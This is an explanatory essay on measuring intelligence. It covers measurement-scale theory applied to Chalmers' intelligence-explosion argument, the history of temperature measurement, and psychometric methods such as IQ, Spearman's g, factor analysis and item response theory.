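# How to measure intelligence, in people and in machines

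## What it takes to turn "more intelligent" into a number

To measure intelligence is to try to express as a number how intelligent a person, an animal or a machine is. The practice began in schools. In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a graded set of tasks for finding children who needed extra teaching, and later psychologists turned the results of such tests into the intelligence quotient, or IQ. Computer scientists have since tried to measure intelligence in machines, partly with mathematical definitions and partly with large collections of test tasks for comparing AI systems. People disagree about what all these numbers mean, partly because they disagree about minds and partly because of questions about numbers that would arise for anything people can rank and want to measure.

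### From an intuition to an order

Most people would agree that a human is more intelligent than a mouse, and that something could in principle be more intelligent than any human. These judgements rank the three, but they don't establish how large the differences between them are, or whether it is meaningful to give those differences a size.

The order may also leave some pairs unranked, which would make it what mathematicians call a partial order. Suppose one system counts as more intelligent than another when it does at least as well on every task and better on some. If one person picks up languages easily but struggles with algebra, and another has the opposite profile, neither ranks above the other, and they are not equal either. The rule doesn't even rank a human above a mouse, because a mouse is better at finding food in the dark by smell. To rank the human higher, somebody has to choose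 which tasks count, or how much each one counts, and that choice is part of the measure.

How much this matters depends on what the word is used for. A good test case is the argument for an "intelligence explosion". The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better machine, and so on. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) broke the argument into numbered premises, so readers can check what each one requires.

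Some claims about greater intelligence require only a ranking. The philosopher Chalmers uses "AI+" for artificial intelligence that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and a ranking is enough to give that term a meaning. It is also enough to describe a series of machines in which each one is more intelligent than its maker. But a series can rise forever without getting far, as the numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on increase at every step but never reach 1.

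The argument's conclusion is about "AI++", which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Comparing these two distances requires a scale on which distances are meaningful. Chalmers supposes that each machine exceeds its maker by at least some fixed amount, δ, but notes that a critic could deny that any number of such steps adds up to AI++. He therefore treats δ as a ratio and defines AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Reaching AI++ then takes 49 generations if each is 10% more intelligent than the last, or seven if each is twice as intelligent. But "100 times as intelligent" is meaningful only if there is such a thing as zero intelligence.

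Chalmers regards the proportionality thesis as his most crucial premise. According to this thesis, increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It fails if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain brings a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. But whether returns diminish depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If five machines, each designed by the one before, have scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, intelligence doubles every time. Replacing each score x with 100x/(1 + x) keeps the machines in the same order but changes their scores to 50, 67, 80, 89 and 94. The gains are then 33%, 20%, 11% and 6%, and the scores approach a ceiling of 100.

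Chalmers grants that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, and he restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive ones well enough. This restriction relies heavily on intuition. We can compare some differences in intelligence intuitively (few would say that two colleagues are as far apart as a human and a mouse), but intuition hardly settles whether the fourth machine improved on the third by 100% or by 11%.

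He also restates the argument without the word "intelligence", using any capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability. This avoids having to define intelligence, but the problem of scale remains. In the restatement, numbers measure a capacity if systems with more of it get higher numbers, so the numbers need only rank the systems. But the condition that drives the explosion compares ratios. If one system has twice the programming ability of another, the best system it can create must have at least twice the programming ability of the best that the other can create. Taking logarithms of all the numbers preserves the order but can make the condition fail.

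Claims about the speed of growth raise the same difficulty. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, separates relative growth, on which going from 1 to 2 units matches going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, on which going from 1 to 2 matches going from 2 to 3. Steady exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. Thorstad is willing to grant the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, and asks for clarification only when the claims become very large, for instance that AI systems became thirty-three million times more intelligent over half a century. That seems the right place to ask, although "10% more intelligent" also requires a scale with a true zero.

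### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for these distinctions comes from a dispute about measuring human sensations, such as the loudness of a tone. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to decide whether this was possible. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed asking what kind of measurement something was instead of whether it was measurement at all. He distinguished the kinds by what one can do to the numbers without losing any of the information they carry.

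| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What the numbers express | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Which is greater | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a above zero | Order and equal differences | Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a above zero | Order, equal differences and ratios | Length, mass, Kelvin |

Temperature shows the difference between the last two rows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, so the first number is no longer twice the second. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the first object is about 10% hotter than the second.

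Suppose three systems, A, B and C, score 40, 60 and 80 on a test. The steps from A to B and from B to C are both 20 points, but if the scale is only ordinal, any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order is equally valid, and it can make either step larger. Squaring the scores and dividing by 100 gives 16, 36 and 64, which makes the step from B to C larger (28 against 20). Taking square roots gives 6.3, 7.7 and 8.9, which makes the step from A to B larger (1.4 against 1.2). If the scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, a natural alternative is to count right answers per wrong answer. That gives 0.67, 1.5 and 4, which makes the step from B to C three times as large as the step from A to B.

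An ordinal scale also cannot tell us which of two teams is better on average, because the answer changes under operations that the scale permits. If A and C form one team and two systems that each score 60 form another, the teams tie on the raw scores. On the squared scores, A and C have the higher average, 40 against 36, and on the square roots they have the lower one.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, and added that they are meant to approximate interval scales. (The psychologist Joel Michell has since raised a more radical objection, that psychologists never established that mental abilities are quantities at all.) Stevens acknowledged that most of his colleagues computed means and standard deviations on ordinal scores. Strictly speaking, they shouldn't have, but he didn't want to outlaw the practice because it often led to fruitful results. He warned that such statistics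 go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. For an intelligence test, nobody usually knows how unequal the steps are.

The journalist Walter Lippmann had raised a similar worry earlier, in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922). He observed that intelligence tests are easy to mistake for something like a ruler or a pair of scales because they give their results in numbers. He argued that people had learned to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers or in bricks.

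### The gap between a score and the thing itself

Researchers can't measure intelligence directly, the way they can measure length with a ruler. Intelligence is a latent variable, which means they have to infer it from several things they can observe, as a doctor infers the severity of a depression from sleep, appetite and mood. Three more terms describe what can go right or wrong in such an inference.

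- **Reliability** is how far a test gives the same result when someone repeats it. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is perfectly reliable.
- **Construct validity** is how far a test measures the thing its makers claim it measures. An arithmetic test made up of long written problems is partly a test of reading.
- **Measurement invariance** is the condition that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group that takes it. A reasoning test in English lacks it for native speakers and beginners, since two people who reason equally well will get different scores.

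Of the three, reliability is by far the easiest to check, because checking it doesn't require knowing what the test measures. Validity and invariance are claims about how the score relates to an underlying property. One way to avoid the difficulty of checking them is to deny that such a property exists.

### Defining the quantity by the test

Percy Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ones and ask himself what they were measuring. In 1927 he wrote that we mean by any concept "nothing more than a set of operations", a view that became known as operationalism. Length, for example, is what you get by laying down a ruler. Nobody can lay a ruler to the Moon, so astronomers time a light signal instead. Bridgman held that this is strictly a different concept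 and should have a different name. He allowed the shared name for practical purposes, as long as the two procedures agree wherever both can be used.

He also warned, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains, that once we attach numbers to a concept, we easily assume the concept extends as far as the numbers do. For example, we write down lengths inside an electron although we have no procedure that would give them a meaning. An intelligence scale that runs smoothly from mouse to human and beyond makes it easy to make the same mistake.

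Psychology had its own version of the doctrine before Bridgman's book came out. In 1923, the experimental psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test." The line has long been read as an admission that the definition is empty, which is a little unfair. Boring called the definition narrow, regretted that his profession hadn't picked a more technical word, and meant the definition to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He reported that people who repeat a test cannot change their scores very much, and that the differences between individuals stay about the same when the group takes a different test. He also reported that some competent army surgeons had scored low, and concluded that tested intelligence is distinct from knowledge and skill.

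The standard objection is that if the test defines the quantity, every new test defines a new quantity. If even a few questions change, last year's scores and this year's no longer measure the same thing, so nobody can say that anything went up. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected to Bridgman's view on these grounds, arguing that science would end up with endlessly many lengths and temperatures. Another philosopher, Donald Gillies, stressed that if the method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid. It then makes no sense to ask whether the test got the surgeons wrong.

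Boring's observation that different tests roughly agree also becomes hard to use. *Operationism again*, an article on Bridgman's legacy in psychology, argues that without an underlying concept to connect them, agreement between two procedures means no more than a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly both reading 37. Boring plainly thought the tests' agreement meant more than that. He described intelligence as a factor common to many tests, which goes beyond the operations of any one test.

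So a strict operationalist cannot ask the interesting questions, and anyone who drops operationalism has to explain how to check a score against something we can observe only through scores. Physicists solved the same seemingly impossible problem for heat.

### How temperature got its units

People could feel that one thing was hotter than another long before they could say by how much. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how that changed in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU lecture slides of the same title, based on the book, reproduce many of the original measurements.

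A thermometer needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early choices listed in the NYU slides include a candle flame and snow (around 1600), the most severe winter cold and greatest summer heat, and the first night frost. Even the boiling point of water was hard to fix. In 1776 the Royal Society set up a committee because the best thermometers of the day gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the air from some water, then heated the water to 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Experimenters eventually got a dependable point by using the steam instead of the water and specifying the pressure.

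With two fixed points one can mark 0 and 100 on any thermometer and divide the space between them into equal parts. Thermometers made in this way with different liquids gave these readings in the same conditions:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

This is the case of the three systems and their test scores over again. All three columns put the five temperatures in the same order. They disagree about the steps. By mercury the four steps are equal, while by water the last is more than eight times the first. (Water is worse than the table suggests: just above freezing it shrinks as it warms, so there it fails even to keep the order.)

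To find out which thermometer liquid is right, we would need to know which one expands evenly as temperature rises, and to know that, we would need a thermometer we already knew was right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, where "nomic" means "to do with laws". We want to know a quantity X but can only observe a quantity Y. To infer X from Y, we need the law that connects them, but we can't test that law without knowing X independently. The same problem arises when X is intelligence and Y is a test score.

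De Luc tried to break the circle by mixing. Equal amounts of water at 0 and at 100 degrees ought to give water at 50, so a good thermometer should read 50 in the mixture. He tested many mixtures, using a scale on which water boils at 80. Where the calculation gave 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury was clearly the closest. But De Luc had replaced an assumption about mercury with the assumption that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature, which the chemist John Dalton denied.

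The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, got further by testing whether thermometers were consistent instead of trying to establish which one showed the true temperature. He varied the construction of thermometers of the same type and checked whether they still agreed. He reasoned that a real property has only one value in a given situation, so an instrument that gives several must be at fault. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 354.0 and another, made with a different glass, read 360.5. Two air thermometers that Regnault filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, which he counted as agreement.

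In testing terms, Regnault's test is a demanding check of reliability. It could show that mercury thermometers were unfit as a standard at high temperatures, but not that air thermometers were right. It might also have left Regnault without a single standard, if two types of thermometer had each passed but disagreed with each other, or if none had passed.

An instrument can also mislead outside the range in which anyone has checked it. In the 1730s or early 1740s Johann Gmelin recorded −120 degrees Fahrenheit in Siberia. He trusted his thermometer because it was "not subject to the same deception as the senses", but its mercury had frozen, which happens at about −40. At the hot end, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. He linked his scale to Fahrenheit's through an intermediate scale based on the expansion of silver, and concluded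 that one of his degrees equalled 130 of Fahrenheit's. A table in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* gives the melting point of silver by his conversion as 4717 degrees Fahrenheit; the modern value is about 1763. His clay may still have ranked temperatures well enough. His critics had no proven standard either, but their several doubtful ones (air, platinum, melting ice) agreed much more closely with each other than with his.

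None of this yet gave a reason to call one degree equal to another. Theory provided one when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, tied temperature to heat engines, which take in heat from something hot, turn part of it into work and pass the rest on to something cold. On the absolute scale that now bears his name, the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the higher one to the heat it gives out at the lower one: T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂. The definition doesn't depend on any particular liquid or gas. The scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as hot as another.

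The modern Kelvin scale was Kelvin's second attempt at a temperature scale. He based the first on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, choosing the degrees so that a unit of heat descending through any one degree would yield the same amount of work. In modern thermodynamics that work is proportional to the temperature difference divided by the temperature, so the first scale is the logarithm of the second and has no absolute zero. Both scales had a respectable theoretical motive, but steps that are equal on one are unequal on the other. Kelvin revised the scale in light of James Joule's work on the conversion of heat into other kinds of energy, so the choice came with a better theory of heat, not from closer study of thermometers.

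Nobody can build an ideal engine, so researchers used gas thermometers, with the help of experiments by Joule and Thomson, to connect the definition to real measurements. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from an inherited standard they cannot fully justify, use it to learn something, and then use what they have learned to correct the standard. Regnault's apparatus is an example. It used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes, and with it he showed that mercury thermometers were unreliable at high temperatures. This was legitimate because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers work well enough in the range where he relied on them.

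Boring's definition makes more sense as the first round of an iteration than as a theory of what intelligence is. He had an inherited instrument, evidence that its results were repeatable, and evidence that other instruments roughly agreed with it. Thermometry was at about the same stage with Regnault. Boring lacked a law connecting the scores to another quantity that already had its own units, as Kelvin's engine connects temperature to heat.

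## The psychometric view: intelligence as what different tests share

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental traits with tests, starts from Boring's observation that tests roughly agree with each other. Unlike Regnault, who compared thermometers of the same type, psychometricians compare tests that look as different as possible, such as defining words and fitting blocks together. They take intelligence to be whatever the results have in common.

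### Binet and Simon's scale

The English scientist Francis Galton expected intelligence to show up in sharp senses and quick reflexes, but failed to find the connection. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, thought that testing the senses for their own sake was a waste of time. He pointed out that Helen Keller was deaf and blind but very intelligent. He considered judgement, or good sense, the essential faculty. He thought memory mattered much less, citing a girl he was studying whose memory was far better than his own but whose judgement was very poor.

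He needed a way to decide which children belonged in the special classes that Paris was about to open. Doctors mostly listened to the parents and hardly looked at the child. But parents who wanted their child to stay in an ordinary school would insist that the child understood everything, and parents who wanted free board and lodging might coach the child to seem slow.

Binet and his colleague Simon replaced the interview with thirty short tests in order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In the fourth, the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a piece of wood. In later tests, the child has to repeat three digits, or put five identical-looking boxes in order of weight. In the twenty-eighth, the child has to work out what time it would be if the hands of a clock showing twenty past six changed places (half past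 four), and in the last, explain the difference between esteem and affection. Binet and Simon chose these thirty by trying out many more on children in a hospital and in primary schools, and keeping the ones that worked. Binet criticised colleagues who designed tests from theory alone.

The scale was supposed to measure natural intelligence and not schooling, so no test required reading or writing. Some required other experience, though. One asked how a fly differs from a butterfly, and Binet warned that an eight-year-old Parisian might never have seen a butterfly. The examiner had to check this first, because otherwise a child could fail for lack of experience rather than lack of intelligence.

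The result showed how many years a child was ahead of or behind normal children. But Binet denied that this measured intelligence, as Michell (2012) stresses in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*.

### From mental age to IQ

In 1908 Binet and Simon regrouped their tests by the age at which normal children usually pass them, which gave every child a mental age. A child who passes the tests typical of eight-year-olds, and none of the harder ones, has a mental age of eight, whether the child is six or eleven.

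Being two years behind is more serious at four than at twelve. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern therefore proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and multiplying the result by 100 gives the original intelligence quotient:

IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

The four-year-old with a mental age of two gets 50, and the twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten gets 83.

Ratios of mental ages are hard to justify, because nobody has shown that a year of mental growth is the same amount at age three as at thirteen. The formula also fails for adults, because performance on the tests stops rising in early adulthood. A normal forty-year-old who does as well as an average twenty-year-old would get an IQ of 50.

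David Wechsler, an American psychologist who published a test for adults in 1939, solved the second problem by comparing people with others of their own age. First comes the z-score, which is how many standard deviations a person is above or below the average of the age group (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Then

IQ = 100 + 15z

If the average raw score in an age group is 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a person who scores 80 has a z of 2 and an IQ of 130. IQ is still called a "quotient", although testers no longer divide by an age.

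An IQ of 130 therefore means that a person did better on this test than about 98% of people the same age in the sample used to standardise it. This percentage assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and test makers normally adjust the raw scores so that they do. The bell shape of IQ scores is thus a product of the scoring, not a discovery about intelligence.

The 100 is only a label for the average, so an IQ of 130 doesn't mean that a person is 30% more intelligent than average. If Wechsler had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would have scored 700, which is 40% above average. IQ scores also don't show that the step in ability from 115 to 130 is as large as the step from 100 to 115. To judge how much a person can do from their IQ, we also need their age, since a child whose IQ stays at 100 from six to sixteen has learned to solve far harder problems.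 The date of the comparison group matters too, because average raw scores rose through much of the twentieth century.

### Spearman's evidence for a general factor

Binet's procedure combines tests of memory, vocabulary and judging weights into one result. The English psychologist Charles Spearman looked for evidence that such different performances belong together. In 1904 he published results from several groups, including the 24 oldest children at a village school and 33 boys at a school that mainly prepared its pupils for Harrow.

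At the preparatory school, he played pairs of tones, and each boy wrote down which was higher. He took the boys' ranks in four subjects from their examinations and adjusted them so that older boys would not look cleverer just because of their age. He also had a ranking of musical talent for the 22 boys who took music lessons. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, a number that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

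| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

(The pitch and music rows cover only the boys who took music lessons.)

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold and have found in nearly every collection of mental tests since. The order of the correlations impressed Spearman even more. Almost everything correlates most with classics, then with French, then English, then mathematics. We would expect this order if all six performances drew on one common ability and classics drew on it most.

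He also argued that the raw correlations are too low, because errors of measurement blur them. His correction divides the correlation between two series of measurements by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

r(true) = r(xy) / √(r(xx) × r(yy))

Here r(xy) is the correlation between the two series, and r(xx) and r(yy) are the correlations of each series with a repeat of itself. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. The bands the man hit in one round correlated 0.74 with those he hit in another, while the woman's correlated 0.36. The bands the man hit correlated only 0.52 with those the woman hit. The formula gives 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, as it should, because both had aimed at the same bands.

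For the village children, the same formula gave a correlation of just over 1 between what the ratings of intelligence had in common and what the tests of the senses had in common. Spearman concluded that the two were the same thing, but the evidence doesn't really support such a strong claim. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the inputs must have been somewhat off. One of them was an average correlation of only 0.25 between the sensory tests, estimated from 24 children. Because the formula divides by the square root of this small number, it magnifies any error in it. The target experiment shows that the arithmetic works when the errors are independent, but it doesn't show that Spearman had estimated them well enough in the village.

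He did find an exception to his rule. Two exercises in Latin had something in common that they did not share with two exercises in French. But he thought this happened only when tests closely resemble each other. Otherwise, he held, performance on each test depends on the general factor, which he later named g, and on a factor specific to that test.

### How factor analysis finds g

Factor analysis is the method of explaining correlations among many scores by a few latent variables. Take four tests and convert the scores on each so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. In Spearman's model, a person's score on test i is

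xᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ

where g is the person's standing on the general factor, on the same kind of scale, and sᵢ is everything specific to the test, including luck. The loading λᵢ is the correlation between the test and g. Suppose that the loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other.

The correlation between two scores on this scale is the average of their product. Multiplying out the first two gives λ₁λ₂g², plus three terms that contain an s. Those three average to zero because the specific parts are unrelated to everything else, and g² averages 1, so the correlation is λ₁λ₂ = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The same rule gives the rest:

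| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | 0.56 | | |
| Test 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Test 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In practice psychologists see only the table and have to work back to the loadings. They first have to ask whether a single factor could have produced it. There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs, and for each split we can multiply the two correlations:

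- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products are equal because each is the product of all four loadings. Spearman called the differences between them tetrad differences, and they are all zero when a single common factor explains the correlations. If tests 1 and 2 were both vocabulary tests, they would share something besides g. Their correlation might then be 0.66, which would raise the first product to 0.198 and make two of the tetrad differences nonzero.

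Once the tetrads vanish, three correlations are enough to recover a loading:

λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

So λ₁ is 0.8. Dividing the other correlations with test 1 by 0.8 gives the other loadings, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. With real data the products never match exactly, so a computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the whole table. For the four school subjects at Spearman's preparatory school, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is fairly close for a sample of 33 boys.

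Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average 44%. That is typical of real batteries (sets of tests given together), where g usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

Even when the loadings are known, a person's g can only be estimated, because each person supplies four scores and the model has five unknowns for that person, g and four specific parts. The best estimate is a weighted sum of the scores, with more weight on the tests that load highly. In this example, that sum correlates 0.89 with g. Longer batteries give more accurate estimates. Wechsler's full-scale scores correlate above 0.95 with estimates of g from the same tests.

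The general factor also describes only differences between people. If everybody's score on test 1 rose by 20 points, or doubled, the correlations and loadings would all stay the same. Factor analysis can therefore show that people who do well on one test tend to do well on another, but it can't show how much intelligence anyone has.

### Broad abilities below g

In Spearman's simplest model, tests have nothing in common except g. Other psychologists, starting with Cyril Burt, soon found that some groups of tests correlated more highly than g could explain. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities instead, including verbal comprehension, memory and reasoning. But people who were good at one of the seven tended to be good at the others, so the abilities also formed a positive manifold.

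Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, divided general ability in two. *Fluid* ability is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, for example to find the rule in a series of abstract figures. *Crystallized* ability is the ability to use knowledge and skills gained through education and experience, for example to explain what a word means. The distinction is useful because fluid ability tends to fall with age while crystallized ability holds up much better, and an average of the two could hide opposite changes.

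The American psychologist John Carroll brought these ideas together in 1993, after reanalysing more than 460 data sets. He arranged abilities in three layers. At the bottom are many narrow ones, such as spelling or memory span. Above them are eight broad abilities, including fluid and crystallized intelligence, and at the top is g. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which has influenced many IQ tests since, merges this scheme with the one that Cattell and his student John Horn had developed. It has about ten broad abilities and some seventy narrow ones under g. (Horn himself wanted to do without the top layer.)

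Researchers fit a hierarchy like this by doing factor analysis twice. The first round explains the correlations between tests with several broad factors. These factors also correlate with each other, and the second round explains those correlations with g. If a vocabulary test loads 0.9 on verbal ability, and verbal ability loads 0.8 on g, the test's loading on g is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The model allows two vocabulary tests to correlate more strongly than g alone would predict, because both also load on verbal ability.

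*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with Spearman's general intelligence, or g, at the top. The explanation of the middle layer is less secure. Cattell and Horn's theory predicted that genes would influence fluid ability more than crystallized ability. Johnson and Bouchard (2005), who accept g, note that studies have repeatedly failed to confirm this, as Horn acknowledged. They consider this a strong refutation of one of the theory's main new predictions, although the distinction between reasoning and knowledge could still be a convenient way to sort tests.

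### Putting different tests on one scale

If one child answers two of three easy questions and another answers two of three hard ones, a count of right answers treats them as equal. Item response theory deals with this by modelling the single question, or item. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, a person has an ability θ, an item has a difficulty b on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

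P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For a person with an ability of 1, this gives an 88% chance on an item of difficulty −1, 73% at difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. The curve that converts the gap into an expected score is called the link function.

Some items distinguish able from less able people more sharply than others do, so the two-parameter logistic model gives each item a discrimination a as well:

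P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Someone whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if a is 2, but only 62% if a is 0.5. A badly worded question that good students often get wrong would have a low a. The parameter corresponds roughly to a loading in factor analysis.

To compare people who took different items, we need the items' difficulties on a common scale. Rasch's formula lets us do this because it can be rewritten as ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b. If the same people take two items, subtracting one equation from the other cancels their ability, θ, and leaves the difference in difficulty. Suppose one class takes items A and B, and B proves 1 unit harder. Another class takes B and C, and C proves 1.5 units harder than B. Then C is 2.5 units harder than A, although no child took both.

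Suppose Mia gets two right out of three items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and Tom gets two right out of three with difficulties 0, 1 and 2. In Rasch's model, the best estimate of ability is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. Mia's estimate is θ = 0.8, because at that ability her chances on the three items are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2. Tom's items are each one unit harder, so his estimate is one unit higher, at 1.8. With only three items each, the estimates have a standard error of about 1.3, so we can't confidently say that Tom is more able. With fifty well-chosen items each, the error would shrink to about 0.3.

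Computerised tests use this by choosing each question based on the answers so far, since a question that is much too easy or too hard reveals little. Binet had already told examiners that with practice they could skip most of the tests and "put the finger upon the decisive test."

The link between the two classes holds only if item B is equally hard for equally able students in both. If B mentions a butterfly and the second class has never seen one, B will be harder for that class, and C will look easier than it is. This is a failure of measurement invariance, and it can distort every score that relies on the link, much as Wedgwood's use of silver as an intermediate distorted all his high temperatures.

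A good fit also doesn't prove that equal steps in θ are equal steps in ability. If we write A for e^θ and B for e^b, Rasch's formula becomes P = A / (A + B), which makes the same predictions. Each one-unit increase in θ multiplies A by about 2.7, so equal steps in θ are unequal steps in A. We can't determine from the data whether θ or A measures ability in equal steps.

### The case for a single general factor

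Spearman, Carroll and later defenders of g start from the positive manifold, the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In a Scottish sample that took eleven subtests of a Wechsler test, all 55 correlations between subtests were positive, ranging from 0.14 between repeating digits and assembling objects to 0.72 between vocabulary and general information. This pattern wasn't inevitable. Time spent on Latin is time not spent on arithmetic, so people who are good at one might have been worse at the other. Whether one cause or many overlapping ones produce the pattern is a separate dispute.

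Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist who defended g for decades, added that loadings tend to rise with the mental work a task requires. For example, repeating a string of digits backwards loads more highly on g than repeating it forwards, although the material is the same. This is some evidence that g reflects more than familiarity with test content.

Wechsler's handbook lists reliabilities between 0.79 and 0.94 for his subtests, and the total score is more reliable than its parts because errors on different subtests partly cancel. If eleven subtests each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.85, and their average correlation is 0.42, as it was in the Scottish sample, their sum has a variance of 11 + 110 × 0.42 = 57.2. Only 11 × 0.15 = 1.65 of that is error, so the reliability of the sum is about 0.97, and an IQ of 130 has a margin of error of about five points either way. People's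 relative positions are also fairly stable over decades. When the Scottish psychologist Ian Deary and his colleagues retested people at 77 who had taken the same test at school at 11, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.6.

But a reliable total could still be an arbitrary mixture. If each battery had its own general factor, g would depend on the battery, and every new test would define a new quantity, which was Boring's problem. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Just one g*. They note that some earlier evidence was weaker than it looked. Researchers had extracted g from the same scores by several statistical methods and found that the results correlated between 0.93 and 1. A mathematical theorem more or less guarantees this for positively correlated tests, so changing the tests is more informative than changing the method.

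The 436 participants, aged 18 to 79, came from a study of twins who had grown up apart and included some spouses and other relatives. Over six days, most of them took 42 tests from three batteries, which different groups of psychologists had designed with different ideas about ability. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, the second emphasised nonverbal reasoning and visualising patterns, and the third was a Wechsler test, with mostly spoken or hands-on answers. The researchers fitted a separate hierarchy of factors to each battery and estimated the correlations between the three general factors, which were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

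These are correlations between latent variables, with error and specific abilities taken out, so they don't mean that a person will get the same score on every battery. If two batteries like the four-test example above measured exactly the same g, the best estimates of g from each would still correlate only 0.78. That figure is more relevant for ranking individuals, and it is a reason to prefer long batteries.

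A replication, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used a very different sample: 500 Dutch seamen of similar age and with a somewhat narrow range of ability. They had taken five batteries, with many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The general factors correlated at least 0.95 in the six pairs of batteries that did not include the Cattell Culture Fair Test. The correlations were lower in the four pairs that did, the lowest being 0.77. Cattell's test has only four tasks, all similar puzzles that require finding the rule behind a pattern, so its common factor probably includes a good deal of skill at that kind of puzzle. Carroll had accepted that a battery's general factor depends partly on which tests it contains.

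I think this is fairly strong evidence that g does not depend on which tests are used, provided they are varied and of the kind psychologists regard as tests of mental ability.

They can't show what would happen with other tasks. Johnson and colleagues dropped a test of aesthetic judgement from one battery because they thought it had no direct relevance to cognitive ability. They left out six other tests, including originality and drawing, to save time and avoid duplication. Researchers still have to choose which tasks count before they do any factor analysis.

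Even within the batteries, g accounts for only about half of the variation in mental ability. In the 2004 study, the loadings ranged from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree. Besides error, the rest includes abilities such as memory span and facility with numbers, which reappeared from one battery to another and which tests can measure about as reliably as they measure g. Two people can therefore both have an IQ of 115 even though one is consistently better with words and the other with shapes.

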